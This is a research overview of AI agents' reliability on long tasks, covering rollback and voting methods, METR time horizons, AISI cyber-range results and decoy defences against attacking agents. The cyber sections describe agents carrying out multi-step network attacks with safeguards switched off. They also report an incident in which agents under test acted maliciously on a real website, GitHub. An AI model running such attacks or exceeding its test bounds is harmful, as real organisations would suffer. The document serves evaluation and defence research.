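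Training with recovery examples and a better way of crediting individual steps raised Qwen3-8B's overall score on two tool-use benchmarks from 39.6 to 45.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning alone reached 41.3, and adding the better crediting raised that to 43.2, so the recovery examples account for only about two points. Ordinary training left the share of wrong steps that the agent later fixed almost unchanged at about 19%, and the full method's share was just 2.5 percentage points higher. In the formula with a recovery share $r$, going from 19% to 21% cuts the rate of harmful errors by only about 3%, so the training helped mainly by making the model commit fewer errors.

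### A million steps without an error

Recovery matters less if a system can stop each error before the next step depends on it. Meyerson and colleagues did this in their million-move run of the Towers of Hanoi. For every move, the system made new calls to GPT-4.1 mini, each containing only the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move. Self-conditioning could not arise because the context held no history of mistakes. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and accepted a move once it led by three votes. The leading models of 2025, working alone, rarely got past six disks, which take 63 moves.

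The steps have to be tiny because voting compares whole answers. If a model gets 99% of moves right, two answers about one move will usually match. But an answer covering 1,000 moves will almost never be entirely right, so a vote will almost never include two correct answers. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that for a task of $s$ moves, the cost grows roughly as $s \ln s$ when each call covers one move, but it grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

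For voting to work, errors also have to be mostly independent. In two separate runs over 10,000 sampled positions, the model never got the same position wrong twice. In the full run, a few positions were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long or badly formatted answers reduced the number of positions where the first two votes were both wrong.

The method suits tasks whose steps someone can list in advance and whose answers software can easily compare. In the database migration, it suits converting one date under a stated rule, but not working out whether an office writes the day first. If the system gets that wrong at the start, every voter applies the same wrong rule, and their agreement makes the result look reliable. An opponent can also cause this kind of shared error deliberately.

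Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models can carry out a known plan over a great many steps. Their tests of a version that also divides up the task itself are at an early stage and use multiplication of large numbers.

### What a rollback leaves unchanged

A rollback restores only what the system saved. Suppose $w$ stands for the saved files and $x$ for everything else, including other people's computers and memories. Going back from step $t$ to step $k$ with a note $m$ then changes

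$$(c_t,\ w_t,\ x_t) \quad\text{to}\quad (c_k + m,\ w_k,\ x_t)$$

After a rollback, the restored context describes the outside world as it was at step $k$, but the world is still at step $t$. This can cause lost state, the same kind of mismatch that made partial rollback so harmful in AgentRewind's trials.

A sent email is the simplest example of an action that an agent can only compensate for, not undo. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) similarly points out that restoring a local file doesn't make anyone forget leaked information they have read.

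If the agent goes back to a point before it sent the email, it may also send it again, unless its note mentions the first one. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 widely used agent frameworks and found none that guarantees a tool call will run exactly once. Reported problems include emails sent twice. Conventional software prevents duplicates by recognising a repeated request, but Wang and colleagues point out that a model rewrites its request each time, so the second may not match the first.

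Deleted data can be recovered only if a saved copy includes it. AgentRewind could restore the Astropy images, but not a customer record deleted from a database on another machine.

A rollback can also restore too much, undoing changes that other people made. If the company restores Tuesday's copy of its new database on Thursday, it removes the swapped birth dates but also loses two days of the clerks' corrections. *ACRFence* lists reports that an undo in Cursor, an AI code editor, reversed the work of unrelated agents. The rollback trials couldn't measure this harm because each agent worked alone.

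Rollback is weakest against an opponent who remembers the first attempt. The mines in Minesweeper stay where they are when the agent goes back, so what it learned still holds. But the former contractor has seen which records the agent checks and can alter different ones the second time. An agent playing the intruder in a security test can restore its own files and notes, but the defender's logs still contain the failed attempt. An opponent may even want a rollback, for example if the restored agent might repeat a payment. None of these trials included an opponent, so their gains are weak evidence about contested tasks.

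Few researchers have worked on these problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Repairs compared with better models

Three of the papers allow a comparison between adding a recovery method and switching to a stronger model:

| Method | Weaker model alone | Weaker model with the method | Stronger model alone |
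|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | GPT-5.4 mini, 33.7% | 51.2% | GPT-5.4, 62.2% |
| Rollback-Induced Reflection | DeepSeek-V3, 62.9% | 69.4% | Qwen3.8-27B, 71.9% |
| ReflectPO | Qwen3-4B, 33.2 | 36.6 | Qwen3-8B, 39.6 |

Switching models helped more than the repair each time. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is the most informative, because Qwen3.8-27B is newer and much smaller. The other two pairs differ mainly in size. But a repair can also help more than switching models. GPT-5.4 with rollback completed 87.8% of the engineering assignments, while the best of seven models without it, Qwen3.7-Max, completed 73.2%.

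Recovery methods seem to remain useful as models improve. Rollback removed 26% of GPT-5.4 mini's failures and 68% of GPT-5.4's. Rollback-Induced Reflection removed 13% of failures for Qwen3-14B, the weakest model in its trial, and 16% for Qwen3.8-27B, the strongest. Stronger models may be better at choosing where to go back to and what to do differently. It is uncertain whether the methods will stay useful, because none of these trials used the leading models of late 2026, which may avoid or repair many of the same errors without help.

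## Benchmarks that measure how long a task agents can finish

METR devised the time horizon to put old and new models on one scale, and its rise is the best-known evidence that agents are getting better at long tasks. Most benchmarks can't show how agents have changed over several years, because older models always failed the tasks that are hard enough to challenge today's models. Trials of recovery methods can't show this either, because they compare a few models on one set of tasks.

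### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Sixty-six take a person 1 to 30 seconds. One of these is to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97, mostly from the HCAST collection, cover software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and take from a minute to about 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how data should be converted to a new format, and write a script that does it. The last seven are eight-hour research problems in machine learning.

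METR first has skilled people attempt the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is 2 hours. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the estimate. Failed attempts don't count, although people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the longer tasks.

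Next, each agent attempts the same tasks several times alone, and a program scores the result. Most tasks are pass or fail. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a success threshold, which the people being timed could also see, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

The third step is to fit a curve to each agent's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original version as

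$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

where $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. A more capable agent has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ controls how much each doubling of task length hurts it. The fit gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones, so that a dozen crossword puzzles don't count as a dozen separate skills.

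Finally, METR reads the horizons off the curve. At 50% success the left side is zero, and at 80% it is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. So

$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}, \qquad t_{80} = t_{50}\cdot 2^{-1.39/\beta}$$

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope $\beta$ of about 0.6. With that slope, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 97% of one-minute tasks, 80% of 12-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

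The horizon is based on how long tasks take humans, not how long the agent takes, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work without supervision. It also doesn't count the agent's actions, but Rein hopes that human time roughly tracks the number of actions a task requires.

The curve also only summarizes the results. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the method to a set of mathematical puzzles and found that switching to an exponential curve left the ranking of the models nearly unchanged. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of how agents fail, which is why it is so hard to choose between the half-life and Weibull readings of METR's data.

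### From under an hour to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the best agent in March 2025, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, a little below the figure Ord used. Across 13 models released since 2019, the horizon had doubled about every seven months, possibly faster from 2024. They repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software problems, and again found exponential growth, with a shorter doubling time.

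The tasks soon began to become too easy for the models. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks by adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53 others. METR (2026) reported that this narrowed the uncertainty. The upper end of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But the new suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them, so the other lengths were estimates.

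According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR estimated that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, fails half the time on tasks of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, describes the benchmark as nearly saturated. To estimate that task length, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails, and few remained.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reported results on new, harder tasks. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and publicly available models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months is five doublings, or one about every four months, though the comparison is rough because the two results come from different tasks. A press article, *AI Can Now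 Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), said models could finish tasks of about a working week, but 27 hours is between three and four eight-hour days.

That figure is also the task length at which the agent succeeds only 50% of the time. If the fivefold gap that Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 between the 50% and 80% horizons still held, the same agent would have an 80% horizon of five or six hours. A company that needs 80% reliability would therefore need to plan around tasks of about that length rather than half a week.

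On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them. The models did worse on tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues nonetheless found models improving on tasks that are hard to score.

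Training is one likely reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check an answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to appear. Quick checks also make recovery easier. In the database migration, an agent can find duplicated rows by counting them, but it has no quick test for whether two similar records belong to one customer. An agent that judges quality poorly without a test would presumably also be slow to notice mistakes that it can't test for. METR's two judgment tasks support this only indirectly, since they measured the quality of the final work, not whether the agent detected errors along the way.

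### Why equal multiples are not equal achievements

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like as much progress as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. This is right only if each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount, as the formula above assumes. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models released up to May of that year.

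They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve $f$, which can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

In a fuller version of the model, each task also has its own difficulty, which can be higher or lower than its length predicts. Difficulty rose with task length almost in a straight line over most of the range, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical 20-minute task was little harder for an AI than a typical 3-minute one.

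An agent's 50% horizon is the length at which $f(\log_2 t)$ equals $\alpha/\beta$. The flatter $f$ is, the less the agent has to improve to lengthen its horizon by a given factor. As an invented example, suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it adds only 0.2. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so moving the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes 0.66 units of improvement, while moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes 3.3, five times as much.

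The evidence for the flat stretch is fairly good. Nguyen and Fithian fitted their statistical models on some groups of tasks and predicted results on the rest. Their predictions beat a version of METR's curve on all 12 measures. Most of the advantage came from six AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual AI models, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

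The cause of the flat stretch is less clear, but it may be partly how people spend their time. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Those minutes make a task longer for a person without making it much harder for an AI.

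None of this undermines the recent trend. Leading models had passed the 30-minute mark by March 2025, so the flat stretch can't explain why horizons doubled so quickly afterwards. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are also nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability directly, and after rescaling, the estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of general ability on these tasks than of literal task length.

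The warning matters more for longer tasks, because those that Nguyen and Fithian studied end at about 30 hours of human time and the straight line may not continue beyond that. If difficulty stays about the same between, say, three-day and two-week tasks, a slightly better model could appear to be far more capable. If difficulty rises steeply, the horizon could stall while models keep improving.

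### What a longer horizon shows about errors

A rising horizon is direct evidence that newer agents fail less often on tasks of the same length. If the hazard rate, or risk of failure per minute of human work, were constant within a task, a horizon 32 times as long would mean that this rate had fallen to about a thirtieth of its earlier level. Errors may still accumulate, but the task length at which they cause an agent to fail half the time has risen from under an hour of human work to more than three working days. This is hard to reconcile with the view that accumulating errors set a permanent limit at any length reached so far.

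Pass-or-fail scores don't show whether agents make fewer mistakes or repair more of them. Kwa and colleagues credit the gains mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use, but the scores combine all of these. In the simple formula with a recovery share, an agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs nothing completes 100 steps 37% of the time, and so does an agent that errs on 10% of steps and immediately repairs nine errors in ten.

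If mistakes became irreversible, the first agent would still succeed 37% of the time, but the second would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, because its score had depended entirely on undoing its errors. Two agents with the same time horizon could therefore pose very different risks when a company gives them access to its only copy of a database.

METR tests a model together with its harness, the software around it, so better note-keeping or compaction can also lengthen the measured horizon. To measure how much recovery contributes, researchers would have to insert the same fault into tasks of different lengths and compare old and new models, as Sah and colleagues did with lost confirmations in office software.

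### What the tasks leave out

METR's researchers acknowledge that their original tasks differ from real work. None involves interacting with another autonomous agent. Very few can be ruined by a single mistake, partly because timing people on such tasks would cost more. Few require careful use of a limited resource. The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it. A program must also be able to score the answer, which rules out much open-ended work.

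The database migration, with its busy clerks and hostile contractor, differs in nearly all these respects. Deleting the wrong table could be permanent, and nobody can write a program that checks whether every customer record was merged correctly. Five of the original tasks asked for code that could withstand an adversary, but that is different from working while an opponent watches and responds. An agent with a 27-hour horizon could therefore have almost any success rate against an active opponent.

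Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much some of these differences matter. They rated the tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including whether a task is novel, limits the agent's resources or takes place in a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length. But their results improved at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves of the suite, with no sign that progress on the messier half was levelling off. This suggests that messiness delays agents' progress rather than stopping it. The study provides weaker evidence about punishing or fast-changing tasks, because the suite contains few of them.

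Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring itself creates a bias, because it selects clear-cut tasks and leaves out the mess of real work. He bases much of his case on success rates inside AI companies, which are a separate kind of evidence. Rein partly agrees, accepting that METR's focus on software can lead people to overestimate what agents can do elsewhere. He says METR focuses on software because it is relevant to the dangers METR worries about, AI developers concentrate on it, and its results are easy to check.

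For some kinds of work, the time a task takes people may not be a useful measure of how hard it is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which human time poorly predicted whether an AI would succeed at understanding videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak link across a broad range of jobs. If a ten-minute task can be as hard for an AI as a ten-hour one, a "time horizon" for that field has little meaning, even if the models are improving.

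### The dispute over human times

The harshest published criticism concerns the human data in the comparison. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's original data is too flawed to support any meaningful conclusion.

He objects that METR recruited people mainly through its staff's professional contacts and had only about three successful attempts per HCAST task. It paid the recruits $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and speed, so someone who didn't expect to be the fastest could earn more by working slowly. The recruits also lacked the background an employee would have. When METR compared contractors with its own engineers on problems in its code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

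Witkin also suspects that some models had seen the answers in training. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in the benchmark. Eleven had published solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

He thinks a better headline result is that no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. But that number is an average over tasks of many lengths, so it can't replace a horizon, and it describes models that are now more than a year old.

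The gap between contractors and METR's engineers is more serious. If it applies to the latest result, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take the person who maintains the code between 1.5 and 5.5 hours. The contractor's time is fairer for judging an agent that doesn't know the code, which is the usual case. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' performance on METR's own problems was consistent with their horizons when the problems' length was measured by contractors' times. But the engineer's time is more relevant to a company deciding whether to give a task to an agent or to its most experienced engineer.

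METR did not comment on Witkin's arguments before the article appeared. It had already given its main answer in the 2025 paper, where it argued that the trend would remain important even if every measurement were wrong by a factor of ten. The arithmetic supports this if the error affects all tasks equally. If every human completion time were ten times too long, the true horizon in November 2026 would be 2.7 hours instead of 27. With the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 27 hours about a year later.

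Witkin replies that the errors are probably not equal. Expertise may save little time on a one-minute task and a great deal on a long one. As an invented example, suppose real experts were no faster on one-minute tasks but ten times faster on 1,000-minute tasks, with the advantage growing steadily in between. The thousandfold range of task lengths would then shrink to a hundredfold, and the doubling time would rise from 3.6 to 5.4 months, so growth would still be exponential but two-thirds as fast.

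*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much such problems could change the results. METR treats each human time as exact, so the check added the uncertainty from few attempts, failed attempts and estimated lengths. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

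One correction, which added people's failed attempts to the data, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which is evidence against Witkin's claim that they are inflated. Someone who gives up after five hours would have needed more than five hours to finish, so leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are.

The check could not rule out every error that affects some tasks more than others. If METR assigned its more skilled people to the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

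## Simulated network attacks with no defender responding

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that researchers build to test attack and defence. When an agent attacks the network in an authorised test, researchers can count how many steps of the attack it completes, so the score doesn't depend on how long the task would take a person. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research organisation, started 2026 with two ranges that no model had finished. By May a model had finished both, and in December AISI reported that two models had solved the hardest range it had built since.

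### Why a network attack tests long tasks

Most steps of an attack depend on earlier ones. The agent starts with little access, and what it gains at one step is often useful only for a later step. It also has to work out what is on the network and keep track of that for hours. Many of its attempts fail, and a failure may mean either that the approach is wrong or that the agent made a mistake in carrying it out. An agent that confuses the two can abandon a route that would have worked, or spend hours on a dead end.

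Tests of single skills miss many of the failures that occur in long tasks. According to *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from the AI security company Irregular, models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix errors they caused.

Single tasks have also become too easy. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported time horizons for short security tasks only with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

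### The 32-step network

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from March 2026, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. No model finished either. The best single run on the company network completed 22 steps, which AISI equated to about 6 of the 14 hours that a human expert would need, so the last ten steps contain more than half the work.

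A month later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts, and its average run got as far as the best run in the March study. (AISI now put the human time at 20 hours, so both estimates are rough.)

| Model | Tokens per run | Average steps completed, of 32 |
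|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100 million | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 |

In the March study, each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of completed steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the trend held up to the largest token budget.

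Adding tokens was a much more expensive way to make progress than waiting two months for a better model. The tenfold increase in tokens gave Claude Opus 4.6 about six more steps. If each further tenfold increase added the same number, Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens to match Mythos Preview's average, and around 40 billion to average all 32 steps. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so a run of 40 billion would cost over $30,000.

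The lack of a plateau still implies that agents got past many of their failed attempts. If one mistake usually ruined a run, most runs would be beyond saving early on and a larger budget would soon stop helping, but agents kept completing further steps. The range made this easier because a failed attempt used only tokens, and even an unreliable agent can succeed if it can keep retrying.

Mythos Preview's ten runs give a rough indication that agents got stuck more often in the later steps. If the chance of getting stuck were the same at every step, a 30% completion rate would imply a chance of 3.7% per step, and the seven unfinished runs would have averaged about 12 steps. They must have averaged nearly 18 to produce the overall average of 22. The later steps also take people longer, so the risk per hour of human work may not have risen.

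By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few runs, the rise from 3 to 6 could be chance, but the same version also finished the industrial range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts by AISI's count in May, and in 2 of 10 in earlier results that The Decoder reported.

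### Where runs stalled

In the March study, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps on the industrial range, and no run got past the third. The first version of Mythos Preview didn't finish that range either, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing parts, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on the 32-step range as far as step 11 and then stalled. On short security tasks, the two models were about equal. This could mean that GLM-5.2 has the individual skills but is worse at using them over a long task. But AISI treats the comparison on ranges as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and points out that the record of a stalled run doesn't show whether the agent lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan.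 Starting a fresh agent at step 11 would help to distinguish these explanations.

Hints are another way to find out what holds agents back. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used them in a benchmark that other researchers can download and rerun. The benchmark has 110 weaknesses in 15 real web applications, and eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. In some tasks the agent must find and exploit weaknesses in an application, and in others it starts from an entry point and must extend its access across a network. The researchers tested six AI systems, each a model with its harness, under the same prompts and step limits.

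The best system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. With more concrete hints about where to look, it completed 33.0% and 46.3%. Missing information therefore explains a good part of the failures. But the agent still failed more than half the tasks with those hints, so it also had trouble carrying out an attack.

These scores are hard to compare with AISI's, because the two groups used different tasks and budgets, and some of the networks in AgentCyberRange include decoys and other defences. Still, GPT-5.5 completed one 32-step attack but failed most of the tasks in another group's benchmark. Liu and colleagues also found that the same system's results varied from run to run. A few complete runs on one range are good evidence that an agent can finish a task of that length, but weak evidence that it will do so reliably elsewhere.

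### Zero Energy

Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route for the agent to find. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether models could discover a way in themselves. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the range took five months to design, build and secure. A security company helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

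The agents received one objective, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and no further guidance. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
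| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. That time is how long the agent worked, so it can't be compared with METR's horizons.

Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove near-perfect reliability, since an agent that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in all twelve about 5% of the time. The figure for GPT-6 Astra also leaves out any runs that didn't finish. Even so, both success rates are far higher than Mythos Preview's on the easier 32-step range in the spring.

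In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. Repairing a broken tool is a form of error recovery, and testing a hypothesis helps an agent find out why an attempt failed. Recovery may therefore have contributed to the result, but AISI's account doesn't show how many errors the agents made or what share they fixed.

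If unrelated slips explained the split between the older model and the newer ones, we would expect some models to succeed only some of the time, because in the basic formula, success on a 500-step task rises from under 1% to 95% only if the rate of fatal errors falls a hundredfold, from 1% per step to 0.01%. It seems more likely that the attack required something the newer models could do but GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't do within its budget, however often it tried. That would fit METR's data, in which repeated runs of the same task usually all succeed or all fail.

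Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack on a well-protected company:

- AISI switched off the models' safeguards, which limit such use in the public versions. It does this to measure what a model can do at most, and had also done it before an incident in August 2026, in which AISI found that agents under test had acted maliciously on GitHub, a real website.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team was present, and neither a person nor an AI responded to the intrusion.
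- A configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so part of the planned difficulty was missing.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users. The machines also lacked recent security updates, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation.

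Zorz reports that AISI thinks a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could each improve the agents' results.

The configuration error is the most serious problem for judging reliability on long tasks, because it shortened the task by an unknown amount. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the error doesn't explain the difference between the models.

### Errors without interference

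These results are strong evidence that accumulated errors need not stop an agent on a task of this length. GPT-6 Astra typically worked towards one goal for almost two days and succeeded in every run that finished. In the earlier study, GPT-4o completed an average of fewer than two steps of a much easier attack.

But a range without a responding defender is easier for an agent. The network changed in ways that mattered to the attack only when the agent acted. No staff were at work, so a fact the agent learned in the second hour was very likely still true in the fortieth. The agent therefore had little need to notice outdated information, which Claude Opus 5 failed to do when the clinic session moved. The automated protection could block an action, but nobody investigated afterwards, removed the agent's access or planted false information.

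Agents on AISI's first two ranges also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said in April that it therefore couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US research organisation RAND, argues that tests should include active defenders, not just passive systems.

Without a defender, a slow success also counts as much as a fast one. If a security team had a hypothetical 5% chance of catching the intruder each hour, a 15.4-hour run would escape detection 45% of the time and a 42.6-hour run only 11% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but their success rates could be very different on a defended network.

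Agents can also get better at long attacks without getting better at avoiding detection. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short challenges. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting weaknesses. Average success in evasion rose only from 51% to 52%.

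## Tests in which an opponent interferes

On an undefended network, an agent can recover from almost any mistake by trying again. An opponent can stop the agent from retrying, so an agent that succeeds without an opponent may fail against one.

RAND argues for such tests partly because the older ones have become easy. In an earlier study, people almost never solved RAND's harder security challenges, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. In 2026, Anthropic's coding agent solved each of them in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. RAND also argues that tests of attack alone don't measure how AI helps defenders. However, tests with active defenders cost more to build, and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

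### How a defender disrupts recovery

A defender can interfere with every part of recovery, from noticing an error to continuing from a sound point.

Decoys make errors hard to notice. A decoy is a fake machine, account or file that a defender places to mislead or expose an intruder. If an agent steals a fake password, nothing in the reply shows that the password is fake. Even if the agent later suspects a decoy, it can't easily tell whether the other things it has learned are also false.

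The agent's state goes out of date when the network changes. For example, the defender may have replaced a password in the agent's notes that worked an hour ago. When the login fails, the agent has to work out whether it made a mistake, the machine has a fault, or someone is responding to its actions. Rollback doesn't help, because it can't restore the old password.

Detection limits how often the agent can try. In the earlier retry calculation, a limit like this cut the agent's chance of completing ten steps from 100% to 3.5%.

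### Decoys as false feedback

In an early test, *Perry* (2025), an attacking agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet stole data in 2 of 10 trials without decoys. It stole nothing in 10 trials with each of three decoy arrangements. The difference of two successes could easily be due to chance, but the agent also spent about 90% of its commands on the decoys, which is much harder to explain by chance.

Fixed decoys seem to work less well on newer models. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six common kinds on six models. On average, the decoys affected fewer than a fifth of an agent's steps. The researchers think capable agents notice inconsistent details and go back to the real target.

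AgentSnare builds a decoy while an AI agent is attacking. When the agent asks for a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one to fit what the agent has already seen. Before the agent receives the file, separate software checks it against a record of everything the decoy has shown so far. Its developers tested AgentSnare on 15 web applications with four attacking models. Half of the agents' tool calls went to the decoys, and when agents reported that they had finished, 89.5% of those reports relied on evidence from the decoy. No agent broke into a real target in three attempts at each of the 60 combinations of application and model.

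These are false successes like the ones in simulated apps, except that someone caused them on purpose. But the agent could still reach the real weakness throughout, so AgentSnare protects a target only while the agent chooses the decoy.

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, removed that condition. They used decoys mainly to identify the attacker. Once a client falls for a decoy, the system sends all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, which holds a fake secret instead of the real one. They tested the system against Claude Opus 4.8 and against ARTEX, an open-source attack program, which ran on a DeepSeek model in this test.

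| Attacker | Tasks | Real target compromised, no defence | Real target compromised, with decoys and copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | the same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

In about half of the defended runs, ARTEX successfully attacked the copy rather than the original. Its planning and error handling worked, but its results were worthless, and it had little chance of discovering this because the copy behaved like the original. In 30 of 120 defended tasks, ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine, although its instructions told it to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. In five of those reports, it correctly labelled another item as a decoy but still accepted the fake secret.

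The evidence is limited because each task ran only once per condition, and nine of ARTEX's runs on the original 40 tasks with the defence were invalid. The researchers designed the decoys after observing Opus 4.8 on those same 40 tasks, so the 20 new tasks are a fairer test. The system also always had correct information about which requests came from the attacker, which a company with thousands of visitors would not have.

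Decoys may add little if a company can fix the weakness itself. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested this with a simulated records service that leaked a working key. A small model stole the records in all 20 sessions with the leak open, in none of 20 with the leak closed, and in none of 20 with a fake key in the leak's place. The fake key did let the system identify and cut off the attacker in 19 of those last 20 sessions. In an exploratory run, another small model ignored decoys placed beside the leak and went straight for the real key.

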